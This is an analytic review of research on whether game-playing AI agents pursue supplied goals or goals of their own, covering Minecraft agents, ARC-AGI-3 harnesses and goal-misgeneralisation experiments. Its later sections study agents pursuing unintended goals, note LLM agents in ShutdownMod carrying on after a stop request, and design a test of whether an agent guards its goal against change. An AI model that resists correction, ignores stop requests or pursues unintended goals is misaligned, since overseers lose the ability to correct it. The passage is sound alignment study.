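In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked whether an agent could learn to find diamonds without interacting with the game during training. They trained a world model on 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had recorded. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to imitate the players on 20 short tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a furnace. It then practised those tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

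In each test, the agent started with nothing and had an hour to play using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes, which no earlier agent had done after training only on recordings. A program gave it 25 instructions in a fixed order, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, rather than a single instruction to find a diamond.

The team also trained versions without task inputs, which makes it possible to see how much the instructions helped:

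| Item obtained | Imitation, no instructions | Imitation with instructions | Dreamer 4 (instructions and practice in imagination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The instructions made little difference to collecting logs but a very large difference to making iron pickaxes. Part of this may come from training with task labels rather than from having the instructions during the test. Still, the simplest explanation is that the agent knew how to do most of the steps but, without the instructions, often failed to do them in a useful order.

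Practice in imagination then improved the later steps most. In episodes that produced an iron pickaxe, it also reduced the average time to get one from 17 minutes to 13. Reinforcement learning therefore made the agent better at carrying out its instructions, but the program still determined which one came next.

Dreamer 4's context covers only 9.6 seconds of play, so it has no lasting record of its goal. It can do without one because the current instruction names the next task and the screen shows what the agent is carrying. But this arrangement would probably handle setbacks badly. If the agent lost its iron pickaxe during the last instruction, the program would keep instructing it to get diamonds instead of returning to the step for making a pickaxe.

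### Tests for a long-held goal

Deleting the iron pickaxe soon after the agent makes it would be a good test for DreamerV3 too. The agent would already have earned the reward for that item, and its inputs would show this, so making another would bring no immediate reward. If it went back for more iron and then resumed digging, that would suggest it was working towards the diamond. If it wandered off, it was probably only working towards the next new item. A rule such as "if there is no pickaxe, make one" could also lead the agent to replace the pickaxe, so the experimenter should vary the circumstances of the loss. For instance, an agent working towards the diamond should not go back for iron if it has a spare pickaxe.

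An experimenter could also block the usual route, for example by removing every tree near the starting point but leaving planks in a village chest. An agent that had learned only to look for trees would keep looking, while one trying to get planks for a tool might take them from the chest. The test would be fair only if the agent had encountered chests in training.

The results of changing a recipe are harder to interpret. *Mars* (2024) makes this kind of change in a simpler game modelled on Minecraft. It alters how terrain and creatures behave and which materials each tool requires, so that ordinary knowledge of the game becomes misleading. A cow might attack the player, for example. But an agent with fixed weights may have no way to learn a new recipe, and would then fail even if it was still pursuing its goal. AdA, which trained on changing rules, would be a fairer subject for this test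 than DreamerV3.

*Auto MC-Reward* (2023) uses a language model to write reward functions for Minecraft agents. With only a sparse reward, its agent could not explore properly for diamonds. With more frequent rewards it could, and the full system succeeded 45.2% of the time on a task that included the search for diamonds. This shows that training needed the extra rewards, but it can't show what the trained agent was pursuing. An agent may need many small rewards to learn a long task and still end up with a goal that covers the whole task.

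The papers on Video PreTraining and the two Dreamer agents mainly report how often the agents obtained each item. We can't tell from those numbers what an agent would do if researchers deliberately set it back.

### Language models and a 27-hour game

The strongest results of 2026 come from agents that use language models to decide what to do. These agents often act through ready-made commands instead of a mouse and keyboard, which removes much of the difficulty the earlier agents faced. For instance, a command to mine diamond ore may look up the nearest ore in the game's data and walk the player there, even if the ore is behind solid rock.

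*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents an hour of game time and compared commands that could use hidden information with commands limited to what the agent had seen or touched. Three medium-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the hidden information and in 32% to 40% without it. The strongest model tested reached one in 72% of runs without it.

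When one of the medium-sized models attempted each stage separately, the hidden information mattered only at stages where the model had to find something out of sight. Yi and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to interpret low diamond counts cautiously, since an agent may know exactly what it is looking for, keep looking and still not find it. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) reports a similar decline along the chain, with success rates of 99% on wood tasks, 52% on iron and 19% on diamond, and attributes the drop at iron to the difficulty of planning how to find and smelt ore.

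In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the much longer task of defeating the Ender Dragon, the closest thing Minecraft has to an ending. To do this, the agents must get diamonds or find a way to do without them, use a portal to a dangerous underworld, collect rare items from the creatures there, and find a second portal in a buried fortress. The agents received one paragraph describing the objective and no strategy. They acted by writing short programs, half of which ran for less than 34 seconds, and they shared notes and messages.

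The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They received no rewards for intermediate items during the game and no list of steps. Two hobby projects had beaten the dragon shortly before, but one used 37 ready-made game commands and the other played in a fixed world with hostile monsters turned off.

Several of the tests above also arose by accident during the run. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the last portal. Two of the agents told a teammate where the items were and when they would vanish, and the teammate collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Later, the dragon kept recovering its health from crystals on top of tall pillars. An agent worked out that the team could destroy the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to reach them, breaking them by hand and digging back down. When the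 dragon got stuck, all four agents deliberately jumped to their deaths, which returned them to their beds and let the empty area reset.

This is goal pursuit by the definition used here, and it lasted more than a day. The agents were given the goal and had help keeping track of it, since they were instructed to save unfinished work and next steps in a lasting memory.

It was also a single run on easy difficulty, and the commands revealed hidden blocks and the dragon's internal state. Faldor and colleagues point out that the model already knew a lot about Minecraft from its training data. It may have read about the usual route and many workarounds for common problems. Repeating the run with changed recipes and creatures, as in *Mars*, would show how well the agents could pursue the same goal when much of that knowledge was wrong.

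## Where goal pursuit sits when a language model drives the agent

The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft pursued a goal for more than a day, but the result alone can't show how much of that came from the language model and how much from the software around it.

The agent's work can be divided into five jobs: setting the task, planning, acting, judging whether the task is done, and remembering what has happened so far. Different models, programs or people can do these jobs, or one model can do several of them in response to different prompts. The table applies this division to the 2023 Minecraft agent Voyager, SIMA 2, and language models playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions.

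| Job | Voyager | SIMA 2 with a user | SIMA 2 practising without a user | A model on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Designers' prompt | User | Designers' prompt | Built into the game but not stated |
| Next task | GPT-4 | User | A separate Gemini model | The model |
| Planning | GPT-4 | SIMA 2 | SIMA 2 | The model |
| Acting | Programs that GPT-4 writes | SIMA 2, by keyboard and mouse | SIMA 2, by keyboard and mouse | The model, by choosing moves |
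| Judging success | GPT-4, under a different prompt | SIMA 2 or the user | A separate Gemini model | The game, by moving to the next level |
| Memory | A library of programs and a list of past tasks | A short history of images and text | The same, plus training on its own attempts | Notes or saved reasoning, depending on the harness |

### Voyager

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. The harness gives GPT-4 a description of the agent's surroundings, possessions and past results, and prompts it to propose a new task that isn't too hard. In a separate prompt, it tells GPT-4 to write a program for the task. The harness then runs the program and returns any error messages so that GPT-4 can revise it. For example, GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", and made a wooden axe instead after an error message showed that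 no such item exists.

In response to a further prompt, GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, the program goes into a *skill library*, and later prompts include the five stored programs that seem most relevant. If GPT-4 is still stuck after four rounds, it chooses another task.

Voyager picks its own tasks, but its prompt sets the ultimate goal, which is to discover as many diverse things as possible. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on Voyager, reports that the prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond.

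In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents tested. Wang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the check on whether a task had succeeded cut it by 73%. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did.

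The percentages show only that the agent needed each part. They are not shares of the credit, since 93 and 73 already add up to more than 100. Two of the parts are GPT-4 itself in different roles. Replacing its choice of tasks with random ones removes the model's judgement about what to try next, so the 93% drop is at least as much evidence that the model matters as that the harness does. A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's.

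In another experiment, the agent started in a new world with no possessions and had three attempts at each of four tasks, such as making a compass. GPT-4 split each task into steps. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without its library it succeeded in 11, but usually needed more rounds. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program that also used GPT-4, failed all 12, but succeeded in four when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library. Voyager without its library differed from AutoGPT mainly in checking whether it had succeeded, which probably explains much of the gap. GPT-4 could apparently recognize an unfinished task, but this helped only if the harness prompted it to check.

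### Pokémon

A Pokémon game takes many hours, far too long for a language model to keep every screen in its context. In public runs that began in 2025, Claude and Gemini played with harnesses that saved notes, and Gemini's also supplied a map of the areas it had explored. Google DeepMind contrasts SIMA 2, which sees only what a player would see, with the Claude run, whose harness gave the model information from the game's underlying state. A model that finishes a game with this kind of help doesn't have to remember where it has been, though it may still be choosing where to go and why.

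This kind of help does little for a weak model. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of language models on video games, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 on Pokémon Red, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. Six small open models all scored zero. One of them, a three-billion-parameter Llama model, still scored zero when the harness added prompts for planning, reflecting on mistakes, or both.

*PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) divides planning, acting and judging among three language-model agents, each with its own memory. It reports results only for the part that fights battles, which won 80.8% of 50 encounters with wild Pokémon, slightly fewer than an experienced player. Battles are short and have an obvious objective, so these results give little evidence about whether the three agents together could keep to a goal for a whole game.

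### What SIMA 2 gets from Gemini

SIMA 2 puts more of the jobs into one network, which began as the small language model Gemini Flash-Lite. Its game training included ordinary language-model data to preserve its existing abilities. Recordings of human play show what players did but not what they were thinking, so Google DeepMind had the larger Gemini Pro write reasoning for a small number of successful examples.

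This written reasoning is a reconstruction and may differ from what the player had in mind. SIMA 2 learned to produce similar text before it acts. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then went there. The reasoning seems to have guided the action, although a network could also have linked "ripe tomato" to red without writing it out. It would help to change the written colour partway through and see which house the agent went to.

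Unlike the first SIMA's training, the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded results, but these were results someone had asked for. Some tasks also gave extra rewards for following instructions closely.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini without the game training to find out how much that training contributed. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The company concludes that acting competently in these worlds does not emerge from training on text and images. That is right about the combined skill of planning and control, but the low scores don't show that planning was missing. A model without game training may correctly plan to chop down a tree but fail to make the mouse movements in time.

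SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate in the environments where it trained, and came close to experienced human players. The comparison slightly understates human ability, because the players had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them.

The tests in unfamiliar games are more relevant to goal pursuit. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, the first SIMA could complete only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. The team used 15 starting conditions for each category, so an agent that completed a task may not do so reliably. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at a sample of the tasks.

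Much of this improvement probably comes from Gemini, whose training data include a lot of writing about Minecraft. SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, though its game training was only in English. It again beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in ASKA, a 2024 Viking survival game that much less has been written about. For instance, it could find a campfire, while the first SIMA failed to recognise one in the new graphics. Recognising campfires is a skill many games share, so the separate-skills view can also explain this example.

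The game training also had a cost. This table gives the change in SIMA 2's scores on three language-model tests, relative to the original Gemini model:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

SIMA 2's mathematics score was about 25% below the original model's after imitation and 15% below it at the end. Google DeepMind calls the losses in mathematics and science modest. They are small compared with the near-total loss of conversational ability in some robot models, but the mathematics loss is not trivial for an agent whose planning depends on its general reasoning.

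The team also tried having Gemini Pro, rather than SIMA 2, handle the long-term planning and memory. Every so often, Gemini Pro processed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction and wrote a summary to use the next time. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a complicated diagram. SIMA 2 carried out instructions much as Dreamer 4 did with its fixed list, except that Gemini Pro could choose each instruction in response to what had happened.

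SIMA 2 also learns when to stop. Its training examples include moments after a task is complete when the right action is to do nothing, and some of the tests limit how much an agent may do after it finishes. If the agent chops down a tree and then stands still, that shows training can make it stop pursuing a supplied goal once the task is complete, but it is weak evidence about what the agent would have done without that training.

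### Practice without human instructions

In a further experiment, Gemini models took over setting tasks and judging success. Based on SIMA 2's play, one model suggested tasks the agent could probably do from where it was. Another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them, but eventually scored above 50 on every task and had a higher average than experienced players. However, the same kind of Gemini model scored both the training and the final evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly.

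The second experiment is less open to this objection. Gemini chose the training tasks, and a person then guided the trained agent through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. In Genie 3, a model that generates realistic 3D worlds, practice in city scenes also improved SIMA 2's scores on most tasks in natural landscapes.

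SIMA 2 did not choose its own tasks in this arrangement. Another network chose them, and the designers had instructed that network to concentrate on skills that help a player advance. If they had asked for tasks about decorating the village, SIMA 2 would presumably have practised decorating. The whole arrangement can, however, decide what to work on next without a person present, which SIMA 2 cannot do by itself.

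### Finding a goal that nobody has stated

All these agents receive a goal in words, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) never tells the player the objective. It lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, alongside exploring, modelling the world and planning. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out what the actions do and what completes a level. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways, but people can solve all the games.

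The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels of which the agent completes the first k:

score = min[ Σ l / Σ′ l, Σ l × min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / Σ′ l ]

Here Σ runs over the k completed levels and Σ′ over all L levels, l is the level's number, hₗ is the number of actions in the human baseline for first-time play, and aₗ is the number the agent took. Later levels count for more, and an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it.

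Suppose a game has three levels. An agent that completes all three with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the second and never completes the third also scores 25%. The same score can therefore come from an agent that has clearly worked out the goal or from one that may have misunderstood something.

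A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't find goals. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible without the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules, which suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty. But discovering rules can also be hard in text. In one game in the DiG-bench benchmark itself, which doesn't include those five, Gemini completed seven of eight levels with the rules and only two without them.

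Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best ARC-AGI-3 score the benchmark's organisers had verified rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. The Decoder reports that the model turned some puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, and that the organisers attributed its lead to better reasoning.

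From September, the leading models came close to perfect scores, but only in some setups. The organisers, ARC Prize, use a standard harness in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. They also test models with a *provider adapter*, which saves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first pair of scores below, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the other two:

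| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's own results page lists 97.7% for the same model, presumably from a setup that saves more of its reasoning.

These results count against the prediction that language models mainly supply patterns from human text and will struggle in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on private games, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, laboratories may have trained their models on similar puzzles, so the results may not show how the models handle an unfamiliar kind of game. The same doubt applies to AdA's success on new XLand tasks.

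Working out a game's goal is also different from having a goal of one's own. Each game's designer decided what would complete a level, so a model that discovers this has found a goal that someone else supplied. ARC-AGI-3 adds evidence that the designer doesn't have to state the goal, because a capable model will infer what it is supposed to do and then do it.

### The same model in different harnesses

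The gap between the two columns might suggest that much of the goal pursuit comes from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed, at first did badly on these games. Its scores tripled when the harness kept the model's past reasoning and condensed long histories. It then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

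The harness in this case contributed memory, but no information about the game's goal and no strategy for finding it. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort setting to 38.6% at the medium one. With the adapter, it stayed above 98% at both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. Astra probably did worse with the standard harness because a model without its earlier reasoning has to keep working out the same things. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

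Other harnesses contribute more than memory. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write a program that imitates the game, check it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games without Schema and 95.4% with it, although the higher score includes a second attempt, at a higher reasoning setting, at games where the first went badly. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model and games in a different harness. In a separate comparison of memory systems, the agents averaged 50.2% with a purpose-built memory and 38.4% when plain text files replaced it. NVIDIA (2026) describes another system, AVO, that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

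Schema's instructions to build a model of the game, test it and plan with it amount to a general method for reaching goals, so part of GPT-5.6 Sol's goal pursuit came from the harness. But the model still had to write a correct program for each game and work out what counted as winning. Models may also soon use this method without being instructed to. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Earlier models needed Schema's instructions to do much of this.

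A good harness can also partly make up for a smaller model. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with an entry that ARC Prize describes as a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs later won the competition with 72.56%, a score that the best models had not reached with the standard harness before November. The entrants could have trained their models specifically for these games, so the harness may not fully explain the result.

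### What fails when a part is missing

One could attribute the goal pursuit to the model, the harness, or only the whole system. The obvious way to choose between these answers is to remove parts, but this has to be done with care. A part can be essential without directing the agent toward the goal. For example, a courier who loses the address book will deliver very few parcels, but that doesn't show that the address book was delivering them.

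How an agent fails is more informative than how far its score drops. GPT-6 Astra still solved many games without enough memory, but it spent more effort on them. Without a check on success, Voyager had no good way to decide whether to move on or try again. Gemini Pro could barely act without game training. The Pokémon agents made no progress with a small enough model, whatever the harness did. In each of these systems, a strong language model supplied most of the ability to find a way to a goal, while memory and checking let it keep going long enough to reach it.

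The goal usually came from outside the model driving the agent. Voyager's was in a prompt, SIMA 2's came from a user or another model, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 built goals into the games. This is close to what the supplied-goals view predicts, and it is also compatible with a fairly strong form of general goal pursuit inside the model.

For predicting what an agent will do, it is still right to attribute goal pursuit to the whole system, meaning the model and its harness together. GPT-5.6 Sol plays these games poorly in one harness and excellently in another, so testing the model in a weak harness can badly underestimate what it will do in a better one.

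Changing a part's contents would be a more precise test than removing the part. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an experimenter could wait until the model had worked out the objective, then edit its saved notes to name a different one. If the model pursued the false objective for the rest of the game, the goal was stored in the notes and the model was pursuing whatever objective was written there. If it noticed that the false objective never completed a level and went back to exploring, something outside the notes was guiding it, such as a general aim of making progress in the game.

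## Whether the agents have goals of their own

An agent with a goal of its own can behave just like one that only follows instructions, as long as the goal and the instructions call for the same actions. For example, a courier who wants to be home by six may look like one who cares only about delivering parcels, until a delivery to a distant address comes in at ten to six. Experimenters can put a trained agent in a similar situation in four ways.

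| Test | What the experimenter does | Expected from an agent with only supplied goals | Expected from an agent with an own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Replaces the instruction partway through | It drops the old goal and pursues the new one | It keeps returning to the same outcome |
| Withhold | Removes the instruction | It steers towards nothing in particular | It steers towards the same outcome in many settings |
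| Conflict | Separates the intended outcome from a cue that always went with it in training | It goes for the intended outcome | It may go for the cue |
| Prevent | Gives the agent a way to stop its instruction from changing | It usually has no reason to interfere | It blocks changes that would get in the way of its goal |

No single result shows whether an agent has goals of its own. An agent may ignore a new instruction because it did not understand it, or follow a familiar cue only because it is repeating a routine. The experimenter also has to check that the agent is still acting competently and can reach the supposed goal by different means.

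### Changing the instruction

Stooke and colleagues changed the XLand agent's goal in the middle of an episode, which had never happened in training. They used 500 held-out tasks whose goals had a single condition, such as being near a purple sphere, and made the episodes 50% longer than usual. The agent had one goal for the first 450 time steps and another for the remaining 900. Only the last 900 steps counted towards its score.

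For comparison, the researchers ran the same test but wiped the agent's memory at the moment of the switch. The scores were almost identical, so the agent that kept its memory pursued its new goal about as well as if it had never had the old one.

This is good evidence that the first goal was supplied, but much weaker evidence that the agent had no goal of its own. Wiping the memory doesn't change the weights, so the comparison could only detect a goal that the agent had taken from its first instruction and held in memory. If training had given the network a lasting preference for, say, collecting purple objects, that preference would have lowered both scores equally.

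The tasks were also undemanding. An agent can satisfy a one-condition goal while doing almost anything else it might prefer, and the other players were inactive. The agent had no way to resist, because nothing it did in the arena could affect its goal input.

A harder version would have the agent build an arrangement of objects, then give it a goal that requires taking the arrangement apart. The early XLand generations might find this easier than other agents would, because self reward-play rewarded them for doing and undoing things.

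Vision-language-action models respond less well to a changed request. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, given a new instruction in a familiar scene, ignored the instruction and acted based on the scene. Two other models, π0 and π0.5, went to where the requested object had been during training. All three failed, but their behavior still depended on the scene or the request, so the failures don't suggest that the robots pursue one outcome regardless of either.

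### Withholding the instruction

Google DeepMind describes a version of the first SIMA that had no instructions as behaving in an "appropriate but aimless" way. For instance, it might gather resources, as players often do, instead of walking where the test required. This version succeeded 11% of the time on the No Man's Sky tasks, compared with 34% for SIMA with instructions.

However, Abi Raad and colleagues had also trained this version without instructions. It was a separate network that had learned what players tend to do, so its behaviour doesn't show what SIMA itself would do without instructions. That would be easy to test, because SIMA already scores every action both with and without the instruction, and an experimenter could use only the scores without it.

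The recordings contain a lot of gathering, which is enough to explain why the agent gathers resources unprompted. Ngo and colleagues would also expect roughly this behavior from an agent that had come to value resources for their own sake. But such an agent should also look for new ways to get resources when the usual ones fail, and behavior described as "aimless" doesn't fit that well.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did remove the instructions from robot policies that had trained with them. They used some simulated scenes that make the task fairly obvious and others that could go with several tasks. The table gives success rates at the original task:

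| Model | Clear scene, with instruction | Clear scene, no instruction | Ambiguous scene, with instruction | Ambiguous scene, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

A fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89% to zero on the clear scenes. A version trained on a different set of tasks fell only from 85% to 82% on the easy ones.

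Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do its task. It did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 in the ordinary runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot model that received "xxx" as its instruction and still reached for the salad dressing to put it in the basket.

When the experimenters removed the salad dressing, the arm still went to its usual place and closed on empty air. This is evidence against the robot having its own goal of putting the salad dressing in the basket whatever it was told, although the original scene alone might suggest one. A goal of its own should also carry over from one scene to the next, whereas these models do whichever task they practised in the scene in front of them. They behave like a set of routines, with the scene determining which one runs.

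Some models depend on their instructions more than this suggests. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that π0.5 and a newer GR00T model react strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to words about direction. The large drops for π0.5 in the table fit this finding.

Withholding the goal from an XLand agent would also be informative, but the result would be hard to interpret. The agent never received a blank goal in training, so strange behaviour might only mean that the network handled an unfamiliar input badly.

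### Setting the goal against a familiar cue

The best-known conflict test uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on algorithmically generated levels that varied a great deal, except that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

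This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The four-square corridor has the same problem, because "walk to the sphere" and "walk right" get the same return as long as the sphere stays in place.

The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

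Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation helped further. Varied layouts alone had not been enough, because the coin's position never changed.

A small amount of the right variety isn't always enough either. In a maze game, the researchers first kept cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

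Another of their games shows how a means can turn into a goal. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the test reversed this ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

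Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to tell a misdirected goal from a broken routine. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, and how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent is

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) / [P(path | goal) + P(path | rule)]

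In a small grid world, this calculation gave 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to where the target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, measuring how well an agent does at the goal it seems to be pursuing. In its version of the keys game, the agent can reach at most three chests in the relevant test levels, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it puts too much weight on collecting keys.

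None of these agents received a goal as input. Moving right was the CoinRun agent's own goal in the same sense that winning is a chess program's own goal, because no instruction could change it. These experiments show that training can produce an unintended goal, but they don't show that this happens when the assigned goal changes between episodes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to the multitask agents. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy.

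This agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence that it was losing points with almost every sphere. An agent that pursued reward flexibly should have stopped following its partner. The result is evidence against the idea that agents will pursue reward just because they can observe it. But training had given this agent no reason to distrust a partner, and Shah and colleagues suggest that training with a wider range of partners might help.

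Two of their other examples show how an unvaried feature can mislead a network:

- An agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents that trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.
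- The language model Gopher received ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the right behaviour was to ask for the missing values first. When it then had to add 6 and 2, it asked what 6 was.

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so a network can have a goal under their definition without representing one or wanting anything. Calling Gopher's question the pursuit of a goal stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since a habit of asking first explains the question just as well. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples give little idea of how common it is.

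### Preferences left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them on a second object. For all 276 pairs of 24 objects, they put each agent in new mazes containing both objects and recorded which one it reached first.

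They tested whether each agent's choices fitted a single set of scores, using the formula

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. An agent that picked objects erratically, or that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would not fit any set of scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

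The agents also still valued features of the first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features.

This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can leave an agent with lasting preferences. But in these experiments the first object was absent from the second stage, so keeping a preference for it didn't reduce the agent's reward. Training in XLand is very different, because the object that earns reward in one episode can be irrelevant or harmful in the next.

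### Giving the agent a way to prevent the change

No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a multitask game-playing agent. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted language-model agents partway through software tasks and found that some occasionally carried on after a request to stop. This doesn't test whether an agent would act in advance to protect a goal it acquired in training.

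A version for XLand could include an object that changes the agent's goal whenever another player touches it. The agent could leave the object alone or carry it out of reach. AdA would be a better subject than the 2021 agents, because it could learn what the object does over several attempts. The experimenter would then vary the current goal and the one that would replace it:

- An agent that just acts on its current input has no reason to touch the object.
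- An agent that pursues reward should guard the object when its current goal is easy and the next one is hard. In the opposite case, it should let the change happen or even bring it about.
- An agent that plans ahead for its current goal might guard the object in both cases, because it would stop pursuing that goal after the change.
- An agent with an own goal should guard the object mainly when the new instruction would interfere with that goal.

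Resistance alone would not show that an agent had a goal of its own, because a supplied goal could also produce resistance if the agent looked far enough ahead.

### What stays constant when the goals vary

There are few direct tests of whether XLand agents have fixed preferences about their world, so the main reason to doubt that they do is their training. XLand goals can include the opposite of any condition, so an agent might earn reward for holding a purple sphere in one episode and for not holding it in another.

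Suppose these two goals are equally common, and the agent can satisfy either of them whenever it tries. At each step, it acts on a fixed liking for the sphere with probability ε, and on its goal input the rest of the time. It earns 1 per step when the goal is to hold the sphere and 1 − ε when the goal is not to. Its average is

1 − ε/2

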